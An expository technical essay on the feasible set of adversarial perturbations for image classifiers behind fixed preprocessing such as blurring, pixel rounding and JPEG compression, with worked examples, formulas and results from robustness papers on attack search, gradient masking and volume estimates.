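# The feasible set of adversarial perturbations under a fixed input transformation

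## Which perturbations count as surviving a transformation?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. The model labels the original correctly and the altered copy wrongly, though a person comparing the two may see no difference, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

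One popular defence applies a fixed transformation, such as blurring, JPEG compression or rounding pixel values, to every image before it reaches the classifier. The aim is to remove the adversarial perturbation while keeping the image recognisable. The perturbations that still cause an error after the transformation make up the feasible set. Papers define this set differently, which changes the numbers they report.

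### Norms, budgets and projected gradient descent

A classifier f takes a colour image x as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of the same length, and the altered image is x + δ. A norm measures the size of δ. The L2 norm is its straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The budget ε is the largest size the attacker may use.

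Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ budget of 8/255 therefore lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by at most 8 levels, or about 3% of the range. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image models, uses an L∞ budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. For ImageNet, it uses an L∞ budget of 4/255. The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different perturbations. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Under the L2 budget, an attacker can instead change a single value by 127 levels on the 0–255 scale. A claim that perturbations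 survive a transformation therefore means little without a specified norm and budget.

The standard way to look for a harmful δ is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) proposed it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. PGD needs a loss, a number that rises as the model's answer gets worse.

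1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step α in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has left the permitted range, and return to step 2.

One round is x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sgn(∇L)), where Π projects the result back onto the allowed set. Attackers usually run between ten and a few hundred rounds, and may restart from other random points.

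### Three sets that are easy to confuse

Let T be the transformation and y the correct label of x. The defended system is T followed by f, treated as a single function f(T(x)). Its feasible set for x contains every δ that meets three conditions:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε,  x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ,  f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y.

Here d is the number of values in the image, and the middle condition keeps x + δ a valid image. In the targeted version, the attacker wants a particular wrong label t, and the last condition becomes f(T(x + δ)) = t. The feasible set is the union of the targeted sets for all wrong labels, so it can have many members even when the set for a particular t is empty. This matters when only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. For example, a malware author wants malicious programs to be classified as harmless, but gains nothing when harmless programs are classified as malicious.

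The targeted form is older. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) posed the task, without any T, as finding the δ with the smallest L2 norm that turns a valid image into one with label t. All of these definitions assume that y is still the right answer for x + δ. Croce and colleagues rely on budgets small enough to guarantee this. The definition in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) instead counts only altered images that a human judge would still put in the original class.

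The undefended set, defined without T, contains every δ within the budget for which f(x + δ) ≠ y. The feasible set can include perturbations outside the undefended set, as an example with a single pixel shows. Suppose the pixel has value 121, the budget is 8 levels, and the classifier outputs A (the correct label) for values from 112 to 122 and B for all others. T rounds to the nearest multiple of ten, with halves rounded up.

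| δ | Altered value | Answer without T | Value after T | Answer with T | Where δ belongs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 121 | A | 120 | A | neither set |
| +3 | 124 | B | 120 | A | undefended set only |
| +6 | 127 | B | 130 | B | both sets |
| −7 | 114 | A | 110 | B | feasible set only |

Counting only whole-number changes, the undefended set has seven members, +2 to +8. The feasible set also has seven: −8, −7, and +4 to +8. Rounding therefore removes +2 and +3 and adds −8 and −7, but comparing only the sizes of the sets would not reveal any change.

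In its everyday sense, "surviving" describes only the overlap, the perturbations that fool the bare classifier f and still fool it after T. The perturbation −7 is outside the overlap because the bare classifier handles it correctly, but it still fools the deployed system, which is what an attacker faces. For security, the feasible set is therefore the one to measure. A study that builds perturbations against f alone and then passes them through T can find only members of the overlap. In the example, it would miss −8 and −7, and if its search stopped at +2, the smallest change that fools f, it would report that rounding works. How often T creates such errors in real images is an empirical question, which *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) examines for compressed images.

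### A stricter definition from malware research

In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) require a realistic attack to survive preprocessing. They consider attacks on real objects, such as a working Android app, where the attacker cannot freely set the classifier's input numbers. They ask the attack's designer to state four constraints in advance: which edits are available, what the edited object must still do, whether it would look normal to a human inspector, and which preprocessing it must withstand.

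For the last of these, they require that preprocessing leave the edited object unchanged, so T(x + δ) = x + δ. Any δ that meets this condition and fools the bare classifier is in the overlap, since T changes nothing. The converse is false. In the one-pixel example, the only reachable value that rounding leaves unchanged is 120, which the classifier gets right. By this definition, no perturbation survives, although seven break the system.

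The condition makes sense for software, because a tool that strips out unused code either deletes the attacker's insertion or leaves it in place. Pierazzi and colleagues kept theirs in place by guarding it with conditions that are always false but that program analysis struggles to recognise as false. Blurring and JPEG compression alter nearly every photograph, attacked or not, so for images it is more useful to ask whether the misclassification persists than whether the perturbed pixels stay the same. Pierazzi and colleagues also applied their four constraints to earlier attacks. They list the preprocessing for a well-known attack on image classifiers as "None explicitly considered". An audio attack survived MP3 compression but not being played over the air.

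Attacks that modify real objects take a lot of computation. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), which studies tabular data, builds on earlier evidence that realistically constrained attacks on the classifier's numerical inputs can replace them and need only a fraction of the computation.

### Errors that need no attacker

Sometimes T alone causes a mistake, so that f(x) is right but f(T(x)) is wrong. Then δ = 0 meets all three conditions, and the feasible set is nonempty at every budget, including zero. The definition includes this case intentionally, because the system does fail on that input. But the defence caused the failure, so a study that counts such failures in an attack's success rate overstates the attack's effect.

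These inputs can be numerous. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, passed ImageNet images through several compression programs before classifying them with a standard ResNet50. Without an attack, accuracy was 70.30% with JPEG and 46.02% with CRDR, a learned compressor, at its low-realism setting. The feasible set contains the zero perturbation for the 54% of images misclassified after CRDR compression. Compression did not cause all of those errors, since the classifier would have got some of the images wrong without it. Stalder and colleagues saw a milder loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 74.5% to 69.0%, when they added a bilateral filter, which blurs an image but preserves its edges. They trained a separate network for each condition, so that gap reflects retraining as well as filtering.

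Papers differ in how they treat inputs that the system misclassifies without any perturbation. Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the share of inputs that the system gets right under every permitted δ. Zero is a permitted δ, so these inputs count as failures. Stalder and colleagues exclude them by defining attacks only for correctly classified images. Pierazzi and colleagues also exclude them, attacking only the 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps in their test set that the classifier had caught.

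Under the third convention, a perturbation survives if it changes the classifier's answer on the transformed input. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, describe the attacker's goal as f(T(x + δ)) ≠ f(T(x)), although they define robustness against the true label. The attacker's goal can never be met by δ = 0. If T makes f classify a cat as a dog, even a perturbation that changes the answer back to "cat" is a successful attack.

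It is sensible to report three accuracies, for f on clean images, for f(T(x)) on clean images, and for f(T(x + δ)) under attack, and to compute the attack's success rate only over images that the defended system classified correctly before the attack. At 4/255, the strongest attacks that Räber and colleagues tried left two compressors with nearly equal robust accuracy, 16.30% for CRDR at low realism and 16.43% for ELIC. ELIC started from 60.03% on clean images, while CRDR started lower because its compression alone caused more errors, so the attacks overturned about 73% of ELIC's correct answers and 65% of CRDR's.

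### What the attacker knows

The feasible set depends only on f, T, x, y and the budget. An attacker's knowledge affects only which members of the set a search finds. Four situations are common, differing in what the attacker knows.

In an unaware attack, the attacker knows nothing of T and searches against f alone. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) studies a case of this kind, in which the attacker has the face-recognition model but must guess which program crops the face. A better-placed attacker can run T and see its outputs but can't compute gradients through it. An attacker who also has T's gradients can run PGD on the whole defended system. Attackers who see only the system's final answers can still use the Boundary Attack from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which starts with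 a large perturbation that already causes an error and shrinks it step by step while preserving the error. Because this attack queries the whole defended system, it accounts for T even if the attacker doesn't know T exists.

Papers use the usual labels for these situations differently. Chen and colleagues use "gray box" for an attacker who knows the model but not the transformation. Räber and colleagues call that attacker "black-box" and use "gray-box" for one who can run T only forwards. A robustness figure "under black-box attack" may therefore refer to an attacker with full access to the classifier's gradients or to one with none.

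In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. They apply Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about its design is public. Recent work on world models, the learned simulators that some control systems use for planning, takes the same position. Under the scheme in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a test of a fixed perturbation on a fixed defence cannot support a claim of robustness to an attacker who knows the defence. The practical reason, according to the benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026), is that attackers who can compute or approximate gradients through the preprocessing can optimise the perturbation to survive it.

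### Why a failed attack does not show that the set is empty

One working δ proves that the feasible set has a member, but proving that it is empty requires ruling out every δ. For a single CIFAR-10 image at 8/255, there are up to 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, whole-number candidates. Random sampling is likely to miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Croce and colleagues point out that solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, even for networks with a single layer. Measured robust accuracy, the share of inputs that withstood the attacks tried, is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

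The bound can be loose simply because the search stopped early. When Räber and colleagues attacked CRDR at its high-realism setting with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 24.36% after ten rounds of PGD and 6.46% after 400, although the feasible sets had not changed. Even a long search doesn't guarantee a tight bound. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on individual images and found that the resulting losses were close together, but they acknowledge that isolated points with much higher loss could exist.

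Gradient masking is a more serious problem. The gradients give the search no useful direction, so it fails even though successful perturbations exist. With Hyperprior, another compressor in the same study, accuracy was 78.73% without an attack and 78.84% under ten-round PGD at 4/255. When Räber and colleagues took gradients from a neural network trained to imitate the compressor, but still used the real compressor to produce answers, accuracy fell to 0.98%. So for at least three-quarters of the images, the feasible set had members that PGD with the true gradients had missed. Replacing the true gradients with random numbers barely changed the original attack's results, which confirms that they carried no useful information.

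Raising the perturbation budget ε is a simple way to check whether an attack's search is working. Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so feasible sets can only grow as ε rises, and at 128/255 an attacker can turn any picture into the same flat grey. Accuracy that doesn't fall as ε rises therefore suggests a broken search. Hyperprior still scored 77.84% at 16/255 after 400 rounds of PGD, while CRDR scored below 2% at that budget on either setting.

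## How does a fixed transformation change the shape of the set?

The transformation T appears in only one of the three conditions that define the feasible set, f(T(x + δ)) ≠ y. Let the error region E be the collection of all images that the bare classifier f labels as something other than y. The condition then requires T to send x + δ into E. The inputs that T sends into E form the preimage of E, written T⁻¹(E), which exists whether or not T has an inverse. The feasible set is this preimage, measured from x and cut off by the budget and the pixel range:

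feasible set = (T⁻¹(E) − x) ∩ {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ}.

Without the transformation, the feasible set has the same formula, with E in place of T⁻¹(E). The transformation therefore reshapes the error region the attacker is trying to reach but doesn't change the perturbation budget.

For every T, two perturbations whose perturbed images have the same output under T either both succeed or both fail, and the attacker cannot exploit the classifier's errors on images that T never outputs. In the earlier one-pixel example, the classifier misclassifies the value 127, but it never receives a 127 after rounding to tens.

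### Linear filters remove some directions and weaken others

A linear filter replaces each pixel with a fixed weighted sum of pixels. T is then a matrix, and T(x + δ) = Tx + Tδ, so the filter changes the perturbation δ in the same way for every image x.

Suppose T replaces both pixels of a pair with their average. Raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the output, so this is a removed direction. In general, a direction n is removed if Tn = 0, and shrinking an image removes most directions. Adding any amount of n to a perturbation doesn't change whether it succeeds, so the feasible set extends in straight lines along n until it reaches the limit of the budget or the pixel range. The attacker gains nothing by moving along n, and under an L2 budget any removed part of δ is wasted, because dropping it shortens δ without changing Tδ.

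Most filters mainly weaken directions of perturbation. If a filter multiplies a pattern's strength by g, its gain for that pattern is g, and an attacker must put in a change of size s/g to deliver one of size s. A Gaussian blur weights neighbouring pixels by their distance from the centre. With a standard deviation of one pixel, it keeps 73% of the height of a wave that repeats every eight pixels, so the attacker must make the wave about 1.4 times as strong. It keeps only 1.4% of the height of alternating light and dark stripes one pixel wide, so the attacker must make them about 70 times as strong. With a budget of 8 levels, these stripes reach the classifier at roughly a tenth of a level. The blur removes no direction completely, but some become too weak to use within the budget.

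Stalder and colleagues extend this rule to smooth nonlinear filters, as part of a theory of filters combined with noise. Near a given image, such a filter behaves like its Jacobian J, the matrix of its local rates of change. A perturbation a that fools the bare classifier must become J⁻¹a to fool the defended system. This changes its length by a factor between 1/λmax and 1/λmin, where λmax and λmin are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of J. (If J isn't symmetric, singular values should be used instead.) If J has no inverse, the filter has eliminated a dimension, and any attack that needs that dimension fails.

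### The smallest successful perturbation of a linear classifier

For a linear classifier, the effect of a filter T can be computed exactly. Suppose the classifier gives an input z the score w·z + b and is correct when the score is positive. The score of the filtered image Tx is the margin, m = w·Tx + b. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·Tδ = (Tᵀw)·δ, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T. The attacker is in effect facing a classifier with weights Tᵀw and must lower its score by at least m.

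Hölder's inequality limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score: |(Tᵀw)·δ| ≤ ‖Tᵀw‖_q · ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The best δ reaches this limit, so the smallest successful perturbation has size

m / ‖Tᵀw‖_q.

For an L2 budget, q is 2. For an L∞ budget, q is 1, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) derives the L2 version for classifiers behind a linear transformation. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) uses the same inequality for regression. There, the worst error is the ordinary error plus the budget times the q-norm of the weights, so it can be calculated without searching for the attack.

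A blur of two pixels is enough to see how much depends on w. Let

T = [[3/4, 1/4], [1/4, 3/4]],

so that each pixel keeps three-quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of its neighbour's. Changing both pixels equally passes through with gain 1. Changing them by equal and opposite amounts has gain 1/2. Set the margin to 1 both with and without the blur.

| Weights w | Tᵀw | Smallest L2 size, no blur | With blur | Smallest L∞ size, no blur | With blur |
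|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.316 | 0.343 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The classifier with weights (1, −1) depends only on the difference between the pixels, which the blur halves, so the attacker needs a perturbation twice as large. The classifier with weights (3, 1) depends mostly on overall brightness, so the required L2 size rises by only 8%. The required L∞ size doesn't rise, because the smallest successful L∞ attack darkens both pixels by 1/4, and the blur preserves uniform changes. The required L∞ size also stays the same for any classifier whose weights all have the same sign, under any blur whose weights are non-negative and sum to one.

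The doubling in the first row also depends on holding the margin at 1. A filter makes the classifier harder to attack only if it reduces the perturbation's effect on the score by a larger factor than it reduces the margin. Suppose that b = 0 and w = (1, −1), so that the answer depends only on which pixel is brighter. The blur halves both the brightness difference in the image and the difference that the attacker adds. An image with a margin of 1 before blurring has a margin of 1/2 afterwards, and the smallest L2 perturbation is still 0.71.

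As a defence, Bhagoji and colleagues kept only the directions in which the training images vary most, found by principal component analysis, and retrained the classifier on the result. For MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 331 of the 784 directions hold 99% of the variance. In an undefended linear classifier, many of the low-variance directions had large weights, since a direction in which images barely differ needs a large weight to influence the answer. The best L2 attack on a linear classifier is a multiple of its weight vector, so much of the perturbation lies along these directions. In their experiments, removing them moved the feasible set further away but didn't empty it. Attackers who knew the defence needed perturbations up to five times as large, while accuracy on clean inputs fell by 0.5–2% in most cases.

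For a neural network, the gradient of the loss replaces w near a given image, and the attacker multiplies it by Tᵀ in the same way. The formula is then only a first-order estimate, which can fail for larger perturbations.

### How much of the budget the set fills

The smallest perturbation gives the distance to the feasible set, but two sets at the same distance can have very different volumes. Let T be an invertible matrix and B the ball of all perturbations within the budget, and leave the pixel range aside. T maps B onto a squashed copy, T(B). It maps the feasible set onto the part of T(B) that causes errors when added to Tx. A matrix multiplies every volume by the same factor, |det T|, so the factor cancels when one volume is divided by the other:

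vol(feasible set) / vol(B) = vol(T(B) ∩ (E − Tx)) / vol(T(B)).

The share of permitted perturbations that succeed therefore equals the share of T(B) that is adversarial. For the two-pixel blur and an L2 budget of 2, B is a disc and T(B) is an ellipse half as wide as B in the direction (1, −1). With a margin of 1 in each case, the blur reduces the successful share from 28% to 9% for w = (1, −1), but only from 40% to 39% for w = (3, 1). The determinant is 1/2 in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

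Stalder and colleagues propose bounding the volume of attacks that remain after a filter by multiplying the original volume by the determinant of J and a further factor for lost length. Under this bound, a strongly contracting filter always seems to leave little volume. In the attacker's own space, however, a smaller determinant makes the preimage of the error region larger. Suppose a filter leaves a two-pixel image unchanged but halves every deviation from it, so its determinant is 1/4. If the error region is a disc of radius 0.1 centred 0.5 away from the image, its preimage is a disc of radius 0.2 centred 1 away, with four times the area. An attacker with a budget of 2 can reach all of it. A contracting filter of this kind makes the set smaller only when it pushes enough of the preimage beyond the budget.

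If T removes a direction completely, its determinant is zero and T(B) has no volume, so the identity doesn't apply.

### Rounding divides space into cells

Unlike with a filter, the effect of a change under rounding depends on the original value. With a step of 10, everything from 15 up to 25 becomes 20, including the value 23. Adding 1.9 to 23 gives 24.9, which still becomes 20, so the perturbation disappears. Adding 2.1 gives 25.1, which becomes 30, so a change of 2.1 turns into a change of 10.

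If original values are spread evenly within their cells, a change of 2.1 crosses a boundary 21% of the time and produces a change of 10 whenever it does. Rounding therefore leaves the average change at 2.1, but each value changes by either 0 or 10. An attacker who knows the boundaries can choose the values that are close to crossing one. Values clustered in the middle of a cell are harder to push across.

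For a whole image, the cells are boxes with one dimension per value. Chen and colleagues treat all images in a cell as equivalent, since the classifier receives the same input for each. The feasible set is then the part of a union of boxes that lies within the budget, and its boundaries inside the budget are cell boundaries rather than the decision boundary of f. Finding the smallest successful perturbation means finding the nearest cell whose rounded image f misclassifies.

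The number of cells within an attacker's reach can be enormous. Chen and colleagues count the rounded values that the attacker can produce for each pixel and multiply these counts. For CIFAR-10 with a palette of 300 colours, they put the median at 300²⁷⁶ cells per image, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies any one of them. The count is low enough to help a defender much only for very simple data, such as digits reduced to black and white.

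An attacker can reach fewer cells when the cells are larger, but larger cells also merge images that the classifier needs to distinguish. Chen and colleagues rounded the colour channels of CIFAR-10 images before passing them to a network trained normally on unrounded images. They ran an attack that accounted for the rounding, with an L∞ budget of 2 levels.

| Values per colour channel | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
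|---|---|---|
| 256 (no rounding) | 95.01% | 4.20% |
| 32 | 94.40% | 4.51% |
| 8 | 83.66% | 9.12% |
| 2 | 38.30% | 18.05% |

Even the coarsest setting left the attacker successful on most images, and by then the classifier was wrong about most of them anyway.

### JPEG step by step

JPEG compression combines linear steps with rounding. The standard, ITU's *Digital compression and coding of continuous-tone still images* (1992), comes from the United Nations agency for telecommunications and is still in force. Shin and Song, in *JPEG-resistant Adversarial Images*, write out the steps that matter for an attack:

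1. **Colour conversion.** The encoder turns each pixel's red, green and blue values into a brightness value, Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, and two colour values, Cb and Cr.
2. **Chroma subsampling.** It averages Cb and Cr over each 2×2 patch of pixels, because people see fine detail in brightness better than in colour.
3. **Cosine transform.** It splits each channel into 8×8 blocks and rewrites every block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from completely flat to a fine checkerboard. Each pattern has a coefficient giving its strength. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026), which designs perturbations to stop people's photos being used for deepfakes, includes the small preliminary step of subtracting 128 from every value.
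4. **Division by a table.** It divides each coefficient by its own step size. At quality 50, the step for brightness is 16 for the flat pattern and 99 for the finest. Quality 25 doubles the steps and quality 75 halves them.
5. **Rounding.** It rounds the results to whole numbers and stores them without further loss.
6. **Decoding.** The decoder multiplies by the step sizes, reverses the cosine transform, spreads the colour values back over their patches and returns to red, green and blue.

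The colour conversion and the cosine transform are both matrix multiplications, as *The Rate-Distortion-Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) points out, and averaging is linear too. The only nonlinear operations are the rounding of coefficients and the final conversion to valid pixel values. After decoding, each coefficient is a whole multiple of its quantization step, so the possible outputs form a grid, which *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) writes out.

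Each cell is the set of images that produce the same file. *What's in the Image?* (Bahat and Michaeli, 2020) presents a decoder that lets users explore such a set, for instance to check whether a blurred digit in a compressed photo could have been a 2 as well as a 7. For a block of brightness values, each coefficient divided by its step can lie anywhere within half a unit of the stored number, so the cell is a 64-dimensional box whose side along each wave pattern equals the step for that pattern. The cosine transform preserves lengths and angles, so the cell is still a box in pixel space, with edges along the wave patterns. An L∞ budget is also a box, but its edges run along the pixel axes, so the two boxes lie at an angle to each other.

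Subsampling the colour channels removes more directions. A 2×2 patch has twelve values before subsampling and six afterwards, four for brightness and two for colour. Any colour pattern that leaves brightness unchanged and averages to zero over every patch disappears, whatever its strength. Bahat and Michaeli compare the images consistent with a linear reduction in resolution to a plane in three-dimensional space, which has no volume, and those consistent with rounding to a cube. By the same comparison, a JPEG cell for a colour image is a long bar, with a cross-section set by rounding and a length along the removed colour directions limited only by the pixel range. Natural images contain very little variation along these directions. In one collection of photographs, Bahat and Michaeli found 99.99998% of the energy of the colour channels in the low-frequency quarter of the coefficients, so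 subsampling restricts an attacker far more than it changes the picture.

How many cells an attacker can reach depends on the pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) show in *Feature Distillation* that an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change any coefficient by at most 8ε. Brightening a whole block by 8 levels reaches this limit for the flat pattern and raises its coefficient by 64, which is four full steps at quality 50. For the finest pattern, a coefficient of zero must change by 49.5 to leave its cell. The attacker can change it by at most about 52.5 with a budget of 8 levels, and a budget of 4 levels is too small to move it out.

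Liu and colleagues conclude that a step larger than 16ε erases the perturbation completely. They treat the rounded sum of image and perturbation as roughly the sum of the two rounded separately, so that any perturbation smaller than half a step rounds to zero. But with a step of 10, a coefficient of 23 rounds to 20, and adding a perturbation of only 2.1 gives 25.1, which rounds to 30. The rule holds for a coefficient in the middle of its rounding cell but fails near the edge.

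In Liu and colleagues' experiments, protection nevertheless levelled off at a step of about 40, far below 16ε, which is 128 for a budget of 8 levels. This may be partly because perturbations made without regard to JPEG are spread across many frequencies. If an attack moves every brightness value in a block up or down by ε, the 64 coefficients of the perturbation have a root-mean-square size of only ε, an eighth of what an attacker could achieve by putting the whole perturbation into the flat pattern. Liu and colleagues found that one such attack had nearly the same strength at all 64 frequencies. A uniform step of 40 also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 7.5%, which they considered unacceptable.

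JPEG is not a single transformation. Bahat and Michaeli note that programs convert the quality setting into step sizes in different ways. *Landscape More Secure Than Portrait?* (2024) reports that the encoder MozJPEG also chooses the subsampling by quality, using none at 90 or above, horizontal only from 80 to 89, and both directions below 80. JPEG still loses information at quality 100 because it rounds with a step of 1.

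Changing the JPEG quality setting moves the boundaries of the quantization cells, so perturbations fitted to one setting may fail at another. Shin and Song attacked a standard ImageNet classifier with an L∞ budget of 1/255, using a smooth approximation of JPEG at quality 25. Accuracy at that quality fell from 60.2% to 12.9%. At quality 75, the same perturbed images reduced accuracy only from 66.3% to 51.8%. The feasible sets for the two settings differ, but an attack designed for both can search for perturbations in their intersection.

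### Filters whose effect depends on the image

Median and bilateral filters have no fixed matrix, so a direction that they remove from one image may pass through in another.

A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. If three neighbouring values are 10, 12 and 50, the output is 12. Adding 30 to the largest value leaves the output at 12, but adding 30 to the smallest gives 40, 12 and 50, which raises the output to 40. For very small changes, the output changes by the same amount as the middle pixel and ignores the others, but a larger change can alter which pixel is in the middle. If no input value changes by more than ε, no median can change by more than ε. This bound gives little protection against an L∞ attack, since darkening every pixel by ε darkens every median by ε.

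A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels, giving more weight to those that are close by and similar in value. An attacker who changes pixel values therefore also changes the weights. Consider two pixels with equal distance weights and similarity weights that follow a Gaussian curve with a standard deviation of 10 levels. The attacker increases the difference between the two pixel values by 2 levels.

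| Difference before attack | After attack | Filtered difference before | Filtered difference after | Change delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 22 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 3.2 |
| 60 | 62 | 60.0 | 62.0 | 2.0 |

In a smooth area, the filter removes almost all of the perturbation. At a strong edge, it leaves the perturbation unchanged because the two pixels barely influence each other. At a moderate edge, it amplifies the perturbation because the larger difference between the pixels also reduces the smoothing. Stalder and colleagues' theory assumes that the filter leaves clean images unchanged and shrinks every deviation from them. They acknowledge that every real filter violates the first assumption, and the bilateral filter in the middle row also violates the second.

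Measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest the benefit is modest. Adding a bilateral filter raised accuracy from 1.3% to 11.9% under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.51, but only from 0.2% to 1.0% under an L∞ attack with a budget of 0.03. The L∞ budget allows larger perturbations overall, which probably explains much of the gap. It also lets the attacker shift the brightness of whole regions, which smoothing does little to prevent.

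## How are the size and dimension of the set measured?

Researchers measure the size of a feasible set in four main ways: the length of the smallest successful perturbation, the success rate of an attack at a chosen budget, the share of all permitted perturbations that succeed, and the number of successful perturbations that point in independent directions. All four apply to both a bare classifier and the defended system f(T(x)). A set can be tiny by one measure and large by another.

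| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest successful perturbation | How large a budget an attacker needs | How many other perturbations succeed |
| Attack success at a given budget | How many test images a particular search can break | How narrowly it succeeded, or whether a failed search missed an error |
| Share of the budget ball | How often a random permitted perturbation causes an error | Whether a deliberate search would find one |
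| Number of independent directions | How many unrelated changes to the input each cause an error | How much of the budget ball the errors fill |

If an attack always found an error when one existed, its success rate at budget ε would equal the share of images whose smallest successful perturbation has length at most ε. Repeating the attack at many budgets would then give the full distribution of these lengths. Real attacks miss some errors, so the measured lengths can be too long and the success rates too low. Only a mathematical proof can show that no permitted perturbation succeeds.

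The smallest perturbation also depends on whether any error counts or only one particular wrong label, which should be harder to force. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) found only a small gap between the two cases on image datasets, and the gap narrowed as the number of input values grew.

### Why distance and volume come apart

If an image's nearest decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance hε, where ε is an L2 budget and h is between 0 and 1, an attacker who heads straight for it needs only a fraction h of the budget. A random perturbation of length ε is spread over all D input values, so it typically moves the image only about ε/√D in that direction. Both figures ignore the limits on pixel values.

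To bound the share of perturbations that succeed, set ε to 1. The successful ones fill a cap of the unit ball, the part beyond a plane at distance h from the centre. No point in the cap is farther than √(1 − h²) from the middle of its flat face, so the cap fits inside a ball of that radius. Volume in D dimensions grows with the Dth power of the radius, which gives

share ≤ (1 − h²)^(D/2) ≤ e^(−Dh²/2).

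An ImageNet photograph at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has D = 150,528 values. If the boundary lies at a tenth of the budget radius (h = 0.1), the share is at most about 10⁻³²⁷. In two dimensions, the same boundary would cut off 44% of the disc. For the photograph, doubling the distance to the boundary lowers the bound to about 10⁻¹³⁰⁷, but the attack still needs only a fifth of the budget. By Hoeffding's inequality, the same bound holds for a linear classifier under an L∞ budget if all its weights are equally large.

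The calculation also covers a linear classifier behind a linear filter, because such a filter keeps a flat boundary flat. In that case, h = m/(ε‖Tᵀw‖₂). Suppose a filter halves ‖Tᵀw‖₂ without changing the margin m, so h rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The share of perturbations that succeed then shrinks by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰, but the attacker only has to make the perturbation twice as long.

Volume is the right measure for unintentional faults, such as sensor noise, but a poor guide to an attack. Stalder and colleagues argue that the adversarial volume must be very small, since otherwise a few samples of random noise would land in it. But even if the volume is very small, every image could have an error close to it.

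### Estimating a share too small to sample

One can estimate the share by drawing random perturbations from the budget ball and counting the errors, but this takes trillions of draws if only one perturbation in a trillion succeeds. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) instead adapts a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which estimates the probability of a rare event from the probabilities of a series of more common ones.

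1. Draw 10,000 random perturbations within the budget. Score each one by subtracting the model's output for the correct label from its highest output for a wrong label. A score of zero or more means an error.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores, and use the lowest score among them as a threshold.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again. Move each copy through many small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the budget or falls below the threshold.
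4. Repeat until the threshold reaches zero, then multiply together the fractions that passed each threshold.

If each of eight rounds keeps a tenth of the perturbations and 30% of those in the ninth round cause errors, the estimated share is 0.1⁸ × 0.3, or 3 in a billion.

Webb and colleagues tested the splitting method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already identified 172 of 500 safety properties that the network could violate. Splitting found violations of all 172, while ten billion plain random draws missed eight. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters.

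Measuring the share of perturbations that are adversarial can reveal changes that a yes-or-no test misses. When Webb and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist L∞ perturbations of up to 0.1, its resistance to perturbations of 0.3 first improved, then began to decline after about 20 passes through the training data.

Splitting needs only the model's outputs, so it can handle a transformation with no useful gradients. However, its theory assumes that scores vary continuously. Coarse rounding makes them change in jumps, so many of the method's small random steps leave the score unchanged.

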